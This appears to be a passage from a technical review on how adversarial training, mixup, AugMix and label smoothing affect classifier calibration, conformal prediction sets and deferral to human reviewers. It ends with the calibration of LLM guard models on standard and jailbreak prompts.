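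Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, describe a simple version. For each of $n$ labelled cases held back from training, take the probability the model gave to the right label and subtract it from 1. Sort these numbers and find the value $Q$ that a share $(1-\alpha)(1+1/n)$ of them do not exceed, where $1-\alpha$ is the target. The set for a new input $x$ contains every label with a high enough probability:

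$$C(x) = \{\,k : p_k(x) \ge 1-Q\,\}$$

If $Q$ is 0.75, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25. An image with probabilities of 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for dog gets both labels, while an image with a probability of 0.9 for cat gets only that label.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses these sets to decide when to escalate. The system accepts the model's answer when the set holds exactly one label and normally sends the case to a person otherwise. It can also use the set to choose the reviewer, by picking whoever has been best at telling apart the labels in it. With the simple score above, an empty set means that no label was likely enough, so the case goes to a person. Some other scoring methods produce empty sets when the model is extremely confident, and the system then accepts the answer.

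If the cutoff $1-Q$ is above 0.5, escalating everything except single-label sets is the same as escalating answers with confidence below the cutoff, because at most one label can reach it. With a lower cutoff, a second label can also reach it, so the model may have to escalate a case even though its top answer is well above the cutoff.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets, so the error rate among accepted cases may be higher than 10%. Suppose 600 of 1,000 inputs get a single label and are accepted. The guarantee allows about 100 sets to miss the right label, and all 100 could be among those 600. The selective risk would then be about 17%. A stricter target makes the sets larger, which sends more cases to people and usually makes the accepted answers more reliable. Bary and colleagues chose the target that gave their combined system of model and experts the highest accuracy in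 tests.

### How large the sets become

In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested how conformal prediction sets change when an attacker alters the images. With ordinary training, the sets contained an average of 1.03 labels on clean CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on clean CIFAR-100 images. Under attack, they grew to include nearly all 10 or 100 classes. The sets still contained the right label often enough, but they gave the operator almost no information, and nearly every case would have gone to a person.

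Adversarial training made the sets useful again. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART, which gives more weight to training examples the model gets wrong. In addition to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used Caltech-256 (photographs of objects in 257 classes) and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). The table gives the average number of labels per set under AutoAttack, with accuracy under the same attack in brackets. The target was for 90% of sets to contain the correct label.

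| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 2.5 (47.8%) | 14.3 (24.9%) | 23.7 (43.4%) | 17.8 (23.3%) |
| TRADES | 2.5 (50.5%) | 12.2 (26.3%) | 22.8 (43.7%) | 22.3 (22.3%) |
| MART | 3.1 (48.7%) | 15.3 (27.4%) | 28.9 (44.6%) | 25.0 (24.0%) |

On all four datasets, MART was more accurate than plain adversarial training but produced larger sets. This resembles the pattern in the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues, where a method could gain accuracy and still be worse at indicating uncertainty. Liu and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their introduction that TRADES follows the same pattern. TRADES produced slightly smaller sets than plain adversarial training on three datasets and larger sets only on CUB-200, where it was also less accurate.

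They attribute large sets to entropy, because models trained with TRADES and MART spread their probability more widely on attacked images. That can't be the whole explanation, because TRADES gave smaller sets on three datasets. But the entropy explanation does fit the result of an attack designed to raise entropy instead of causing errors. Under this attack, the average set on CIFAR-100 had 27.7 labels with TRADES and 23.8 with plain adversarial training.

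You can't tell from average set size how many cases go to people, and Liu and colleagues do not report the share of single-label sets, but their figures do imply a minimum share of cases that go to people. An accepted single-label set either contains the right label, which requires the model's top answer to be right, or misses it. The share of accepted cases therefore can't exceed the model's accuracy plus the share of sets that miss. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training had 47.8% accuracy under attack, and 6.8% of its sets missed. At most 54.5% of the images could be accepted, so at least 45% would go to reviewers. The minimum is 67% on CIFAR-100, 51% on Caltech-256 and 69% on CUB-200.

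By the same reasoning, lost accuracy gives reviewers more work even when nobody is attacking. On clean CIFAR-100 images, accuracy was 68.9% with plain adversarial training and 59.7% with MART. If 10% of the sets miss the right label, reviewers would have to see at least 21% of cases with plain adversarial training and 30% with MART.

These sets are probably smaller under AutoAttack than they would be if an attacker altered every image. With plain adversarial training, the average set on CIFAR-100 had 14.3 labels under AutoAttack but 23.8 under 100 steps of projected gradient descent. On Caltech-256, the averages were 23.7 and 43.2. AutoAttack reduces accuracy more than projected gradient descent does, so its smaller sets are surprising unless many of the images in that test were unaltered.

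Liu and colleagues made the sets smaller by changing the training loss. One change penalises high entropy, and another gives more weight to examples whose correct label the model ranks near the top but not first. The second change reduced the average set size for plain adversarial training from 14.3 to 11.6 labels on CIFAR-100 and from 23.7 to 18.5 on Caltech-256. A reviewer might find a shorter list more helpful, but the number of escalated cases falls only if more sets shrink to a single label. The model's top answer also became less accurate, which could send more cases to reviewers.

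The entropy penalty would be riskier in a system with a fixed confidence threshold. Lower entropy generally means higher confidence, whether or not the answer is right, so more errors could pass the threshold. Conformal prediction avoids this problem if the operator recomputes the cutoff after training.

### A theory of why robust models have smaller sets

Qian and Xing try to explain why adversarial training shrinks the sets under attack. Suppose the model gives the right label a probability $P$ and divides the rest among the other $K-1$ labels at random, favouring none of them. The expected number of wrong labels in the set is then at most

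$$(K-1)\left(1-\frac{1-Q}{1-P}\right)^{K-2}$$

The fraction is the probability a label needs to enter the set divided by the total probability left for all the wrong labels. When the fraction is larger, fewer wrong labels can enter. With 100 classes, raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 lowers the bound from 13.7 wrong labels to 0.65.

An attack reduces the probability of the right label, and adversarial training limits that reduction. A higher $P$ leaves less probability for the wrong labels. It also lowers $Q$, so each label needs more probability to enter the set. Both effects make the fraction larger. In the published theorem, adversarial training instead makes the fraction smaller, and the bound rises with the fraction. Both claims are wrong, but the errors cancel out, so the conclusion still holds.

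The assumption about wrong labels is less realistic. An attack that makes a model classify a cat as a dog concentrates the wrong probability on one label, and a model may confuse some bird species far more often than others. The theory also assumes that adversarial training works under attack, so it doesn't predict whether TRADES or MART will have larger sets than plain adversarial training.

Qian and Xing trained a ResNet-50d and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The adversarially trained models had substantially smaller prediction sets under attack, as Liu and colleagues also found. However, Qian and Xing used a one-step attack for both training and testing, which is much weaker than AutoAttack or 100 steps of projected gradient descent.

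Liu and colleagues computed the cutoff using images altered by the same attack as the test images, which requires knowing the attack in advance. Qian and Xing varied the two attacks separately, which shows what happens if the operator misjudges the attack. If the test attack was stronger than the one used to compute the cutoff, the sets contained the right label less often than intended. Computing the cutoff with a stronger attack protected against this. According to their theory, it also makes the sets larger, although the change was small in their tests. An operator who prepares for strong attacks may therefore send more clean cases to people.

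### When reviewers can't keep up

A long review queue can lead to more accepted errors, even if the model has correctly identified its doubtful cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which escalated cases wait for a limited number of experts. Each wrong accepted answer has a cost $c_e$, each escalation has a fixed review cost, and each queued case adds a waiting cost every period until an expert has dealt with it.

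They prove that the best policy still uses a threshold, but one that moves with the queue. If $b$ cases are waiting at time $t$, the system should escalate an answer when its chance of being right is below

$$\tau_t(b) = 1 - \frac{M_t(b)}{c_e}$$

Here $M_t(b)$ is the cost of adding one more case to the queue, including its review and the extra waiting it causes. Without waiting costs, the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If the queue is full, the system has to accept every answer, however doubtful.

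Suppose an accepted error costs 100 and a review costs 5, as in the earlier examples. An expert has a 50% chance of completing a case in each period, and each waiting case costs 0.5 per period. For the last case of the day, the confidence threshold for accepting an answer is 0.945 if the queue is empty, 0.845 if 10 cases are waiting and 0.745 if 20 are waiting. The system should send an answer with a 20% chance of being wrong to a reviewer in the first two situations and accept it in the third. Earlier in the day, adding a case costs at least as much because it can also delay cases that arrive later.

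An underconfident model can fill the human review queue with correct answers. In the one-input example, a team that can review 400 of every 1,000 clean cases would keep up with the ordinary model but would fall 242 cases behind per 1,000 with the adversarially trained one. Lowering that model's confidence threshold for escalation would prevent the backlog.

It doesn't solve the problem if the ranking is worse. In the bell-curve example, the team had to review 315 of every 1,000 images to catch 80% of the plain adversarially trained model's errors, and the system accepted the other 30 errors. With the same 315 reviews, the team would catch about 107 of the TRADES model's 155 errors, and the system would accept the other 48. The TRADES model therefore lets through 60% more errors for the same workload, even though the two models have almost the same accuracy.

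Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, but tired or rushed reviewers make mistakes, so a growing queue could also reduce the benefit of each review. Bary and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to limit experts' workloads, and some of the methods they survey include such limits when deciding which cases to escalate.

An operator who replaces a model also has to learn how reliable the new one is at each confidence level. In the system that Saketos and colleagues study, only escalated cases show whether the model was right, and only after an expert has worked through the queue. If early results overstate the model's accuracy at some confidence level, the system stops escalating those answers and gets no further results to correct the estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by using a cautious estimate of accuracy, which rises as more reviews confirm the model's answers.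 It therefore escalates more at first, but it also accounts for the length of the queue.

The tests used mathematical and medical questions answered by language models. Taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could handle every case immediately, but it was needed to keep costs low when cases had to wait.

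## What do data augmentation and soft labels do to confidence?

Many developers use data augmentation instead of adversarial training to make image classifiers more robust. Some augmentations keep each training image's label. The best of these improve calibration on distorted images, mainly by making the model more accurate. Others blend the labels of two images, which also lowers the model's confidence directly. Blending can bring confidence closer to accuracy on average but also make wrong answers harder to tell from right ones.

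Blended labels are one kind of soft label, a training target that spreads probability over several classes. Label smoothing, another kind, takes a little probability from the correct class and shares it equally among all classes. It isn't robustness training, because it leaves the inputs unchanged, but it is relevant here because augmentation recipes often include it or blend labels in some other way, and because its effect on escalation is easier to analyse.

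### Keeping the label or blending it

Cutout and added noise change an image but not its label, so training still pushes the model towards 100% confidence in "cat" for an altered picture of a cat.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed a more varied scheme that also keeps the label. AugMix makes three distorted versions of one image, applying one to three random operations such as rotation to each. It averages the three versions with random weights and blends the result with the original. Training then penalises the model if its class probabilities for the original image, $p_0$, differ from those for two augmented copies, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

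$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \frac{w}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move further apart. Like the TRADES penalty, this one doesn't use the label.

Mixup blends two different training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, together with their labels:

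$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

$\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and varies at random during training. Suppose it is 0.8, and a pixel has a brightness of 200 in a picture of a cat and 100 in a picture of a dog. The blended pixel has a brightness of 180, and the label is 80% cat and 20% dog. A model that answers "cat" with 99% confidence and assigns the rest to "dog" gets a loss of 0.93 on this image, while one with 80% confidence gets 0.50. If the label had been 100% cat, the losses would have been 0.01 and 0.22, and training would have favoured the more confident model.

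CutMix instead pastes a patch from one image into another and splits the label between their classes by area, so if the patch covers a quarter of the picture, its class gets 25% of the label.

### Mixup improves calibration when the blending is mild

Developers draw $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution whose shape depends on one setting, $a$. When $a$ is small, $\lambda$ is usually close to 0 or 1, so one image dominates the blend. On average, the dominant image supplies 84% of the label at $a = 0.4$ and 75% at $a = 1$.

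Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) reported early on, in *On Mixup Training*, that mixup lowers calibration error with several networks and image datasets, including ImageNet. In their ResNet-18 results, calibration depended heavily on the strength of the blending. The mild setting was $a = 0.4$ on CIFAR-10 and $a = 0.5$ on CIFAR-100.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
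|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, mild | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, $a = 1$ | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing | 95.5% | 0.089 | 79.1% | 0.066 |

Mild and strong blending gave almost the same accuracy, but strong blending made the model underconfident and raised its ECE about fivefold on CIFAR-10. A developer who chose the blending strength by accuracy alone could easily miss this. Thulasidasan and colleagues suggest that some blends look like real images of one class but carry a mixed label, which would teach the model to be unsure about real images too.

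Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested whether the improvement in calibration came from the blended images or the blended labels. When they blended the images but gave each blend the full label of its dominant image, most of the improvement disappeared, so they attribute much of the improvement to the soft labels.

Blending also seems to prevent memorisation, because mixup rarely produces the same blend twice, whereas ordinary training repeats the same images. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained mixup networks for 1,000 passes through the data, and calibration error did not rise over time. This fits the earlier finding that adversarially trained networks become overconfident as they memorise their training images.

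Mixup also lowered confidence on some inputs that belonged to no known class. In a test with one network, the AUROC for distinguishing photographs of known classes from pure noise rose from 0.73 to 0.96. It rose only from 0.81 to 0.83 for distinguishing them from photographs of unknown classes, which an operator is more likely to encounter than noise.

### Averaging networks can make mixup too cautious

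Averaging the predictions of several networks and training with mixup both lower confidence, which helps when a model is overconfident. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) showed that using both can make the model underconfident.

The experiments trained large networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with strong blending ($a = 1$) and tried three ways of averaging predictions. Mixup raised accuracy each time but also raised ECE on clean images. The table shows ECE for the averaged predictions of four separately trained networks. The third row shows a repair called CAMixup.

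| Training of the four networks | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, distorted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 0.8% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 6.2% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| CAMixup | 1.9% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| AugMix | 0.6% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 6.7% |

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the averaged mixup networks were right 97.1% of the time. If they were underconfident at every level, their average confidence was about 91%. A system that escalates answers below 0.95 confidence could then send reviewers many correct answers. On distorted images, the lower confidence helped, because the networks without mixup were overconfident there.

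Some of this underconfidence comes from strong blending, which also made Thulasidasan and colleagues' single networks underconfident, but averaging adds to it. On CIFAR-100, Wen and colleagues found that an averaged mixup model was more underconfident than a single mixup network. Label smoothing combined with averaging caused the same problem, especially at smoothing strengths of 0.2 and above. They report the problem on ImageNet too, though mixup raised ECE there only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

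CAMixup applies mixup only to classes where the model is overconfident. It chooses these classes after each pass through the training data by comparing confidence with accuracy for each class on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, it used mixup in more than 80% of passes for cats and dogs, which the network often confused, and in less than 10% for cars and ships. CAMixup removed most of the extra calibration error on CIFAR-10 but only a little over half of it on CIFAR-100.

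Wen and colleagues argue that AugMix avoids the problem because it leaves labels unchanged. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, but on clean CIFAR-100 images AugMix raised the ECE of the four-network average from 2.1% to 5.1%. Leaving labels unchanged therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration after averaging.

### AugMix makes fewer errors on distorted images

Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with other methods on the 15 kinds of distortion in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They left out training operations that overlapped with the test distortions, so the models hadn't trained on them. They measured calibration as the root mean square of the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The table averages results over four network designs.

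| Training | Errors, distorted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Cutout | 30.2% | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| CutMix | 30.3% | 4.2% | 19.6% |
| Mixup | 23.5% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| Adversarial training | 27.2% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

AugMix reduced errors on distorted images by 57% and calibration error by 63%. Most of its calibration improvement could come from making fewer mistakes, as with the small-budget adversarial training that Kireev and colleagues tested. Mixup halved calibration error but reduced errors by only 19%, so much of its improvement must come from lower confidence. It also more than doubled calibration error on clean images, probably because the model was underconfident there. Adversarial training showed a pattern similar to Mixup's but made more errors on clean images (17.3%,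 against about 5% for the other methods).

Neither Cutout, which keeps labels unchanged, nor CutMix, which blends them, reduced errors on distorted images. CutMix was better calibrated than standard training on clean images, so blending labels does not always harm calibration there. The kind of image paired with the blended label also seems to matter.

Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with averaging and tested the models on distorted ImageNet images. Calibration error stayed nearly constant as the distortions became stronger, even though the models made more errors, so confidence fell roughly as much as accuracy did. This helps escalation because more cases drop below the confidence threshold when the model becomes less reliable.

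These tests measured calibration but not whether wrong answers received lower confidence than correct ones. AugMix's consistency penalty could preserve confident wrong answers, as the TRADES penalty may, even if calibration error falls.

### Better calibration with worse ranking

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.90. Its ECE is 0.099, which is poor, but a threshold of 0.95 sends all 100 errors to reviewers and nothing else. If a new training method gave every answer a confidence of 0.90, ECE would fall to zero, but no threshold could separate the errors from the right answers.

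In practice, a training method can improve calibration while making confidence somewhat less useful for detecting errors. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, trained classifiers with several methods known to improve calibration. On CIFAR-10, mixup reduced ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% for a 110-layer ResNet and from 3.0% to 1.4% for a DenseNet, but AUROC for error detection fell from 0.908 to 0.869 for the ResNet and from 0.929 to 0.912 for the DenseNet.

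This is partly because soft labels lower confidence in right answers. With mixup and label smoothing, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank over all answers but grew among the right ones. Confidence in right answers then overlapped more with confidence in wrong answers. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many popular calibration methods and many methods for detecting unfamiliar classes hinder error detection.

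Zhu and colleagues also tested focal loss, which gives less weight to training examples that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. It improved the ResNet's calibration, lowering ECE from 4.1% to 1.6%, and left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.907.

### Why label smoothing protects likely errors

Label smoothing is the clearest case of this problem because Xia and colleagues traced it to the training loss. With $K$ classes and smoothing strength $\alpha$, the target is $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ for the correct class and $\alpha/K$ for every other class. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the correct class gets 90.01% and each of the others gets 0.01%.

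Smoothing would not harm the ranking if the model fitted these targets perfectly. For a class with true probability $q$, the model would then report $(1-\alpha)q+\alpha/K$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and many classes, a true probability of 0.9 would become about 0.81 and one of 0.4 about 0.36, so the order would stay the same. The damage arises because real networks fit some inputs better than others.

Training changes each logit $z_k$ according to the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss rises as the logit rises. Let $p_k$ be the model's probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ the true one. The gradients for ordinary training and for label smoothing are

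$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{smoothed}}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \left[(1-\alpha)\,q_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}\right]$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of smoothing alone:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{smoothed}}}{\partial z_k} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\partial z_k} = \alpha q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

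For the class the model chooses, the true probability is one minus the chance of an error, $1-P_{\text{error}}$. Training moves logits against the gradient, so compared with ordinary training, smoothing pushes the top logit down by

$$\alpha\,(1-P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, smoothing's extra downward push is about 0.090 for a prediction with a 10% chance of error and 0.040 for one with a 60% chance. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence more for predictions that are likely right than for those that are likely wrong.

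Suppose the network gives each of these predictions a confidence of 0.9. Ordinary training leaves the better one at 0.9, which is correct, and pushes the other down with a gradient of 0.50. Label smoothing changes the two gradients to 0.09 and 0.54. Confidence in the likely error still falls faster, but the difference between the gradients shrinks from 0.50 to 0.45.

These numbers are for a single training step, so we can use them to explain the direction of the final change in the logits, but not to predict its size. Xia and colleagues found the expected pattern in trained models. Among ResNet-50 answers with similar confidence, the top logit was higher for wrong answers than for right ones after label smoothing, but about the same for both after ordinary training.

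### Confident mistakes on sketches

Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet several times, changing only the strength of label smoothing. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the models answered every case. But when the error rate among accepted answers had to be at most 1%, the smoothed models could answer almost no cases.

They also trained networks with and without smoothing to label every pixel in street scenes. Both networks mistook part of a pavement for road, but the one trained without smoothing was much less certain, so a confidence threshold would have been more likely to catch its mistake.

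Smoothing should do more damage on inputs the model fits poorly. To test this, Xia and colleagues evaluated networks trained only on photographs on a combined set of 40,000 ordinary photographs and 50,889 sketches of ImageNet objects. The table covers the most confident 10% of the ResNet-50's answers on that set (about 9,090 answers).

| Smoothing strength | Sketches accepted | Error rate, sketches | Error rate, photographs | Accepted errors in total |
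|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.2% | 168 |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 2.3% | 470 |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 3.3% | 774 |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 3.8% | 905 |

Even the weakest smoothing nearly tripled the number of accepted errors, and the strongest multiplied it by more than five. Every model accepted the same number of answers, so recalibrating confidence or moving the threshold would not explain the difference. Smoothing moved more sketches into the most confident group, and the model got a larger share of those sketches wrong. Accepted errors rose even though smoothing reduced the overall error rate on the combined set.

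The vision transformer showed the same pattern more weakly. Its error rate on accepted sketches rose from 6.3% without smoothing to 11.9%, 13.9% and 20.0%. Smoothing also worsened the risk-coverage curves in smaller tests on customer records and film reviews, though less so on the customer records.

Label smoothing may explain why some very accurate public classifiers, such as EfficientNet-V2-XL, are poor at giving their errors lower confidence than their correct predictions. Xia and colleagues found label smoothing in the public training code for EfficientNet-V2. It is so routine on ImageNet that papers don't always mention it. Anyone comparing an augmented model with an older one should therefore check the full training recipe before blaming the augmentation.

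### Repairing the ranking without retraining

Logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva used to rescore the public classifiers, can recover much of the ranking that label smoothing damages. It subtracts the average logit, $\bar z$, from every logit, and then divides the highest result by a measure of the overall size of the logits:

$$s = \frac{\max_k (z_k-\bar z)}{\left(\sum_k |z_k-\bar z|^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}}$$

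The operator chooses the power $r$ using labelled cases held back from training. Xia and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 8 and kept the one that gave the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve.

The repair works because softmax confidence depends on the gaps between logits, while the normalised score depends on their ratios. For example, suppose a model with 1,000 classes gives one input top logits of 10 and 8 and another input 12 and 10, with all other logits zero. The gap between the top two logits is 2 in both cases, and softmax gives confidences of 0.85 and 0.88. With $r = 5$, the normalised scores are 0.945 and 0.935, so the input with the larger top logit now ranks lower.

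After label smoothing, a larger top logit at the same confidence suggests a likely error. Logit normalisation ranks such answers lower, so a threshold can catch them. Without smoothing, the top logit gives no such sign, which explains why normalisation barely helped the models that Xia and colleagues trained that way.

In the tests, normalisation brought the smoothed models close to the ordinary ones, and the smoothed models kept their slightly higher accuracy at full coverage. Some confident errors remained after normalisation. In one street scene, a large misclassified area still ranked high in confidence, with or without smoothing.

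The normalised score is also not a probability, so an operator can't use Chow's rule to set the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews. The operator must instead choose the threshold using labelled cases.

Giving $\alpha$ a negative value during training might reverse the damage, but Xia and colleagues tried this and could not get training to run stably. Compared with ordinary training, a negative value would push the top logit up, and more strongly for likely right answers than for likely errors. But it also puts the targets outside the range from 0 to 1, so the model can never reach them and the loss keeps driving the logits further apart.

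### Does mixup do the same damage?

Mixup also softens labels, but the derivation for label smoothing doesn't directly apply to it because mixup changes the images too. Xia and colleagues left the analysis of mixup for later work. Zhu and colleagues tested both methods on clean CIFAR-10 images. They reported AUROC and the share of errors accepted by a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers.

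| Network | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: mixup | AUROC: smoothing | Errors accepted: ordinary | Errors accepted: mixup | Errors accepted: smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.819 | 45% | 41% | 45% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.853 | 33% | 31% | 34% |
| DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.845 | 38% | 38% | 40% |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.860 | 42% | 38% | 41% |

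Mixup lowered AUROC in all four networks, but by much less than label smoothing did. At the lenient threshold shown on the right, neither method did much harm, and mixup helped a little. The damage must therefore be among more confident answers, which only a stricter threshold would send to reviewers. Label smoothing's near-zero coverage at a 1% error rate is consistent with this.

*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar comparison that also included accuracy. It comes from the same research group and uses some of the same networks, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. The AUGRC values in the table are calculated from accuracy and AUROC using the formula given earlier. Each cell shows the result for ordinary training first and mixup second.

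| Network and dataset | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% → 94.7% | 0.901 → 0.862 | 0.0069 → 0.0083 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.9% → 96.7% | 0.931 → 0.908 | 0.0035 → 0.0035 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% → 94.9% | 0.931 → 0.899 | 0.0048 → 0.0062 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 73.3% → 75.1% | 0.849 → 0.846 | 0.065 → 0.060 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.8% → 82.5% | 0.885 → 0.876 | 0.036 → 0.033 |
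| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.0% → 77.8% | 0.862 → 0.861 | 0.051 → 0.049 |

On CIFAR-10, mixup raised accuracy for the ResNet and the DenseNet but worsened AUGRC. Removing easy errors can't produce that combination, so mixup must have damaged the confidence ranking. On CIFAR-100, AUROC changed little and the gain in accuracy improved AUGRC. The Wide ResNet's result on CIFAR-10 is uncertain because its AUROC with mixup varied a lot between training runs.

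The better model for escalation can depend on the threshold. Suppose an operator runs both versions of the ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and sets each threshold to accept 95% of that model's correct answers. Reviewers get about 79 images from either model, but the operator accepts about 25 errors from the ordinary model and about 22 from the mixup model. The ordinary model can do better at a stricter threshold. *OpenMix* plots accuracy against the share of rejected cases, and the curves cross. Mixup might therefore help an operator who escalates only a few doubtful cases but hurt one who needs very few accepted errors.

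RegMixup, a variant that trains on ordinary images as well as blended ones, avoided most of the loss. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.894 for the ResNet, 0.923 for the Wide ResNet and 0.920 for the DenseNet, each about 0.01 below ordinary training. It was also more accurate than ordinary training, and its AUGRC was better for all three networks. At the lenient threshold, however, it accepted a larger share of its errors than ordinary training did, 51% against 43% for the ResNet. Because RegMixup made fewer errors overall, the ResNet would accept about 25 errors per 1,000 images with either training method.

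## What happens in language models and safety classifiers?

Adversarial training seems to change a language model's confidence very little, judging by the few tests that come close to measuring it. Other kinds of training, and even the wording of the instructions, can change confidence or how often the model escalates much more. An operator's escalation threshold can therefore stop working even without robustness training.

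### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so an operator has to decide how to turn these probabilities into confidence in an answer. This is easy when the answer is a single label, as with guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label a chatbot's prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Applying softmax to the logits of the two label tokens gives a probability for each label. The guard's confidence is the larger of the two, which is never below 0.5.

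For longer answers, the operator can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even if the provider hides the token probabilities. The operator can also sample several answers and see how often they agree, or ask the model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct and read the probability of "yes". Another option is to train a separate predictor that combines several of these signals.

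Stated confidence is less useful for agents that work through many steps. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

Content moderation is the best-studied use of escalation with language models. Guard models usually either allow or block a message, but an operator could use the models' confidence to send doubtful cases to a person.

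### Guard models under attack

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and judged six of them to be overconfident. On one large set of prompts, three well-known guards, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, gave most of their answers a confidence above 90%.

Calibration also varied greatly between datasets. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%. It was 4.4% and 6.3% on the two prompt datasets that contain only harmful prompts, where a guard that flags too much scores well. It was highest on a dataset in which 69% of the prompts are safe. Datasets also define "unsafe" differently, so some of the guards' errors may be disagreements about policy.

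The table compares the guards' average ECE on the seven standard prompt datasets with their ECE on jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

| Guard model | ECE, standard prompts | ECE, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 69.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 59.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 46.2% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 40.4% |
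| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 54.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 34.9% |

WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts. F1 is high only if a guard flags most harmful prompts and most of its flags are right. Liu and colleagues cite this score to warn that an accurate guard can still be poorly calibrated. But WildGuard also had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the six guards, so the comparison is no evidence that robustness worsens calibration. It doesn't rule that out either, because no two of the guards differ only in whether their training included jailbreak prompts.

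WildGuard's F1 score of 92.8% and ECE of 34.9% are also hard to reconcile. The F1 score means that at least 86.6% of its answers were right, so even if it had been 100% confident in every answer, its ECE could not have exceeded 13.4%. Unless the two scores rest on different calculations, WildGuard must have had low confidence in many right answers, with an average of at most 75% across all the answers it got right. If it was that unsure, a strict threshold would overload reviewers, mostly with jailbreak prompts that it had already labelled correctly.

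Standard calibration methods did not fix the miscalibration. Temperature scaling reduced WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) on jailbreak prompts only from 34.9% to 34.3%. With two classes, it also cannot change the ranking of cases.

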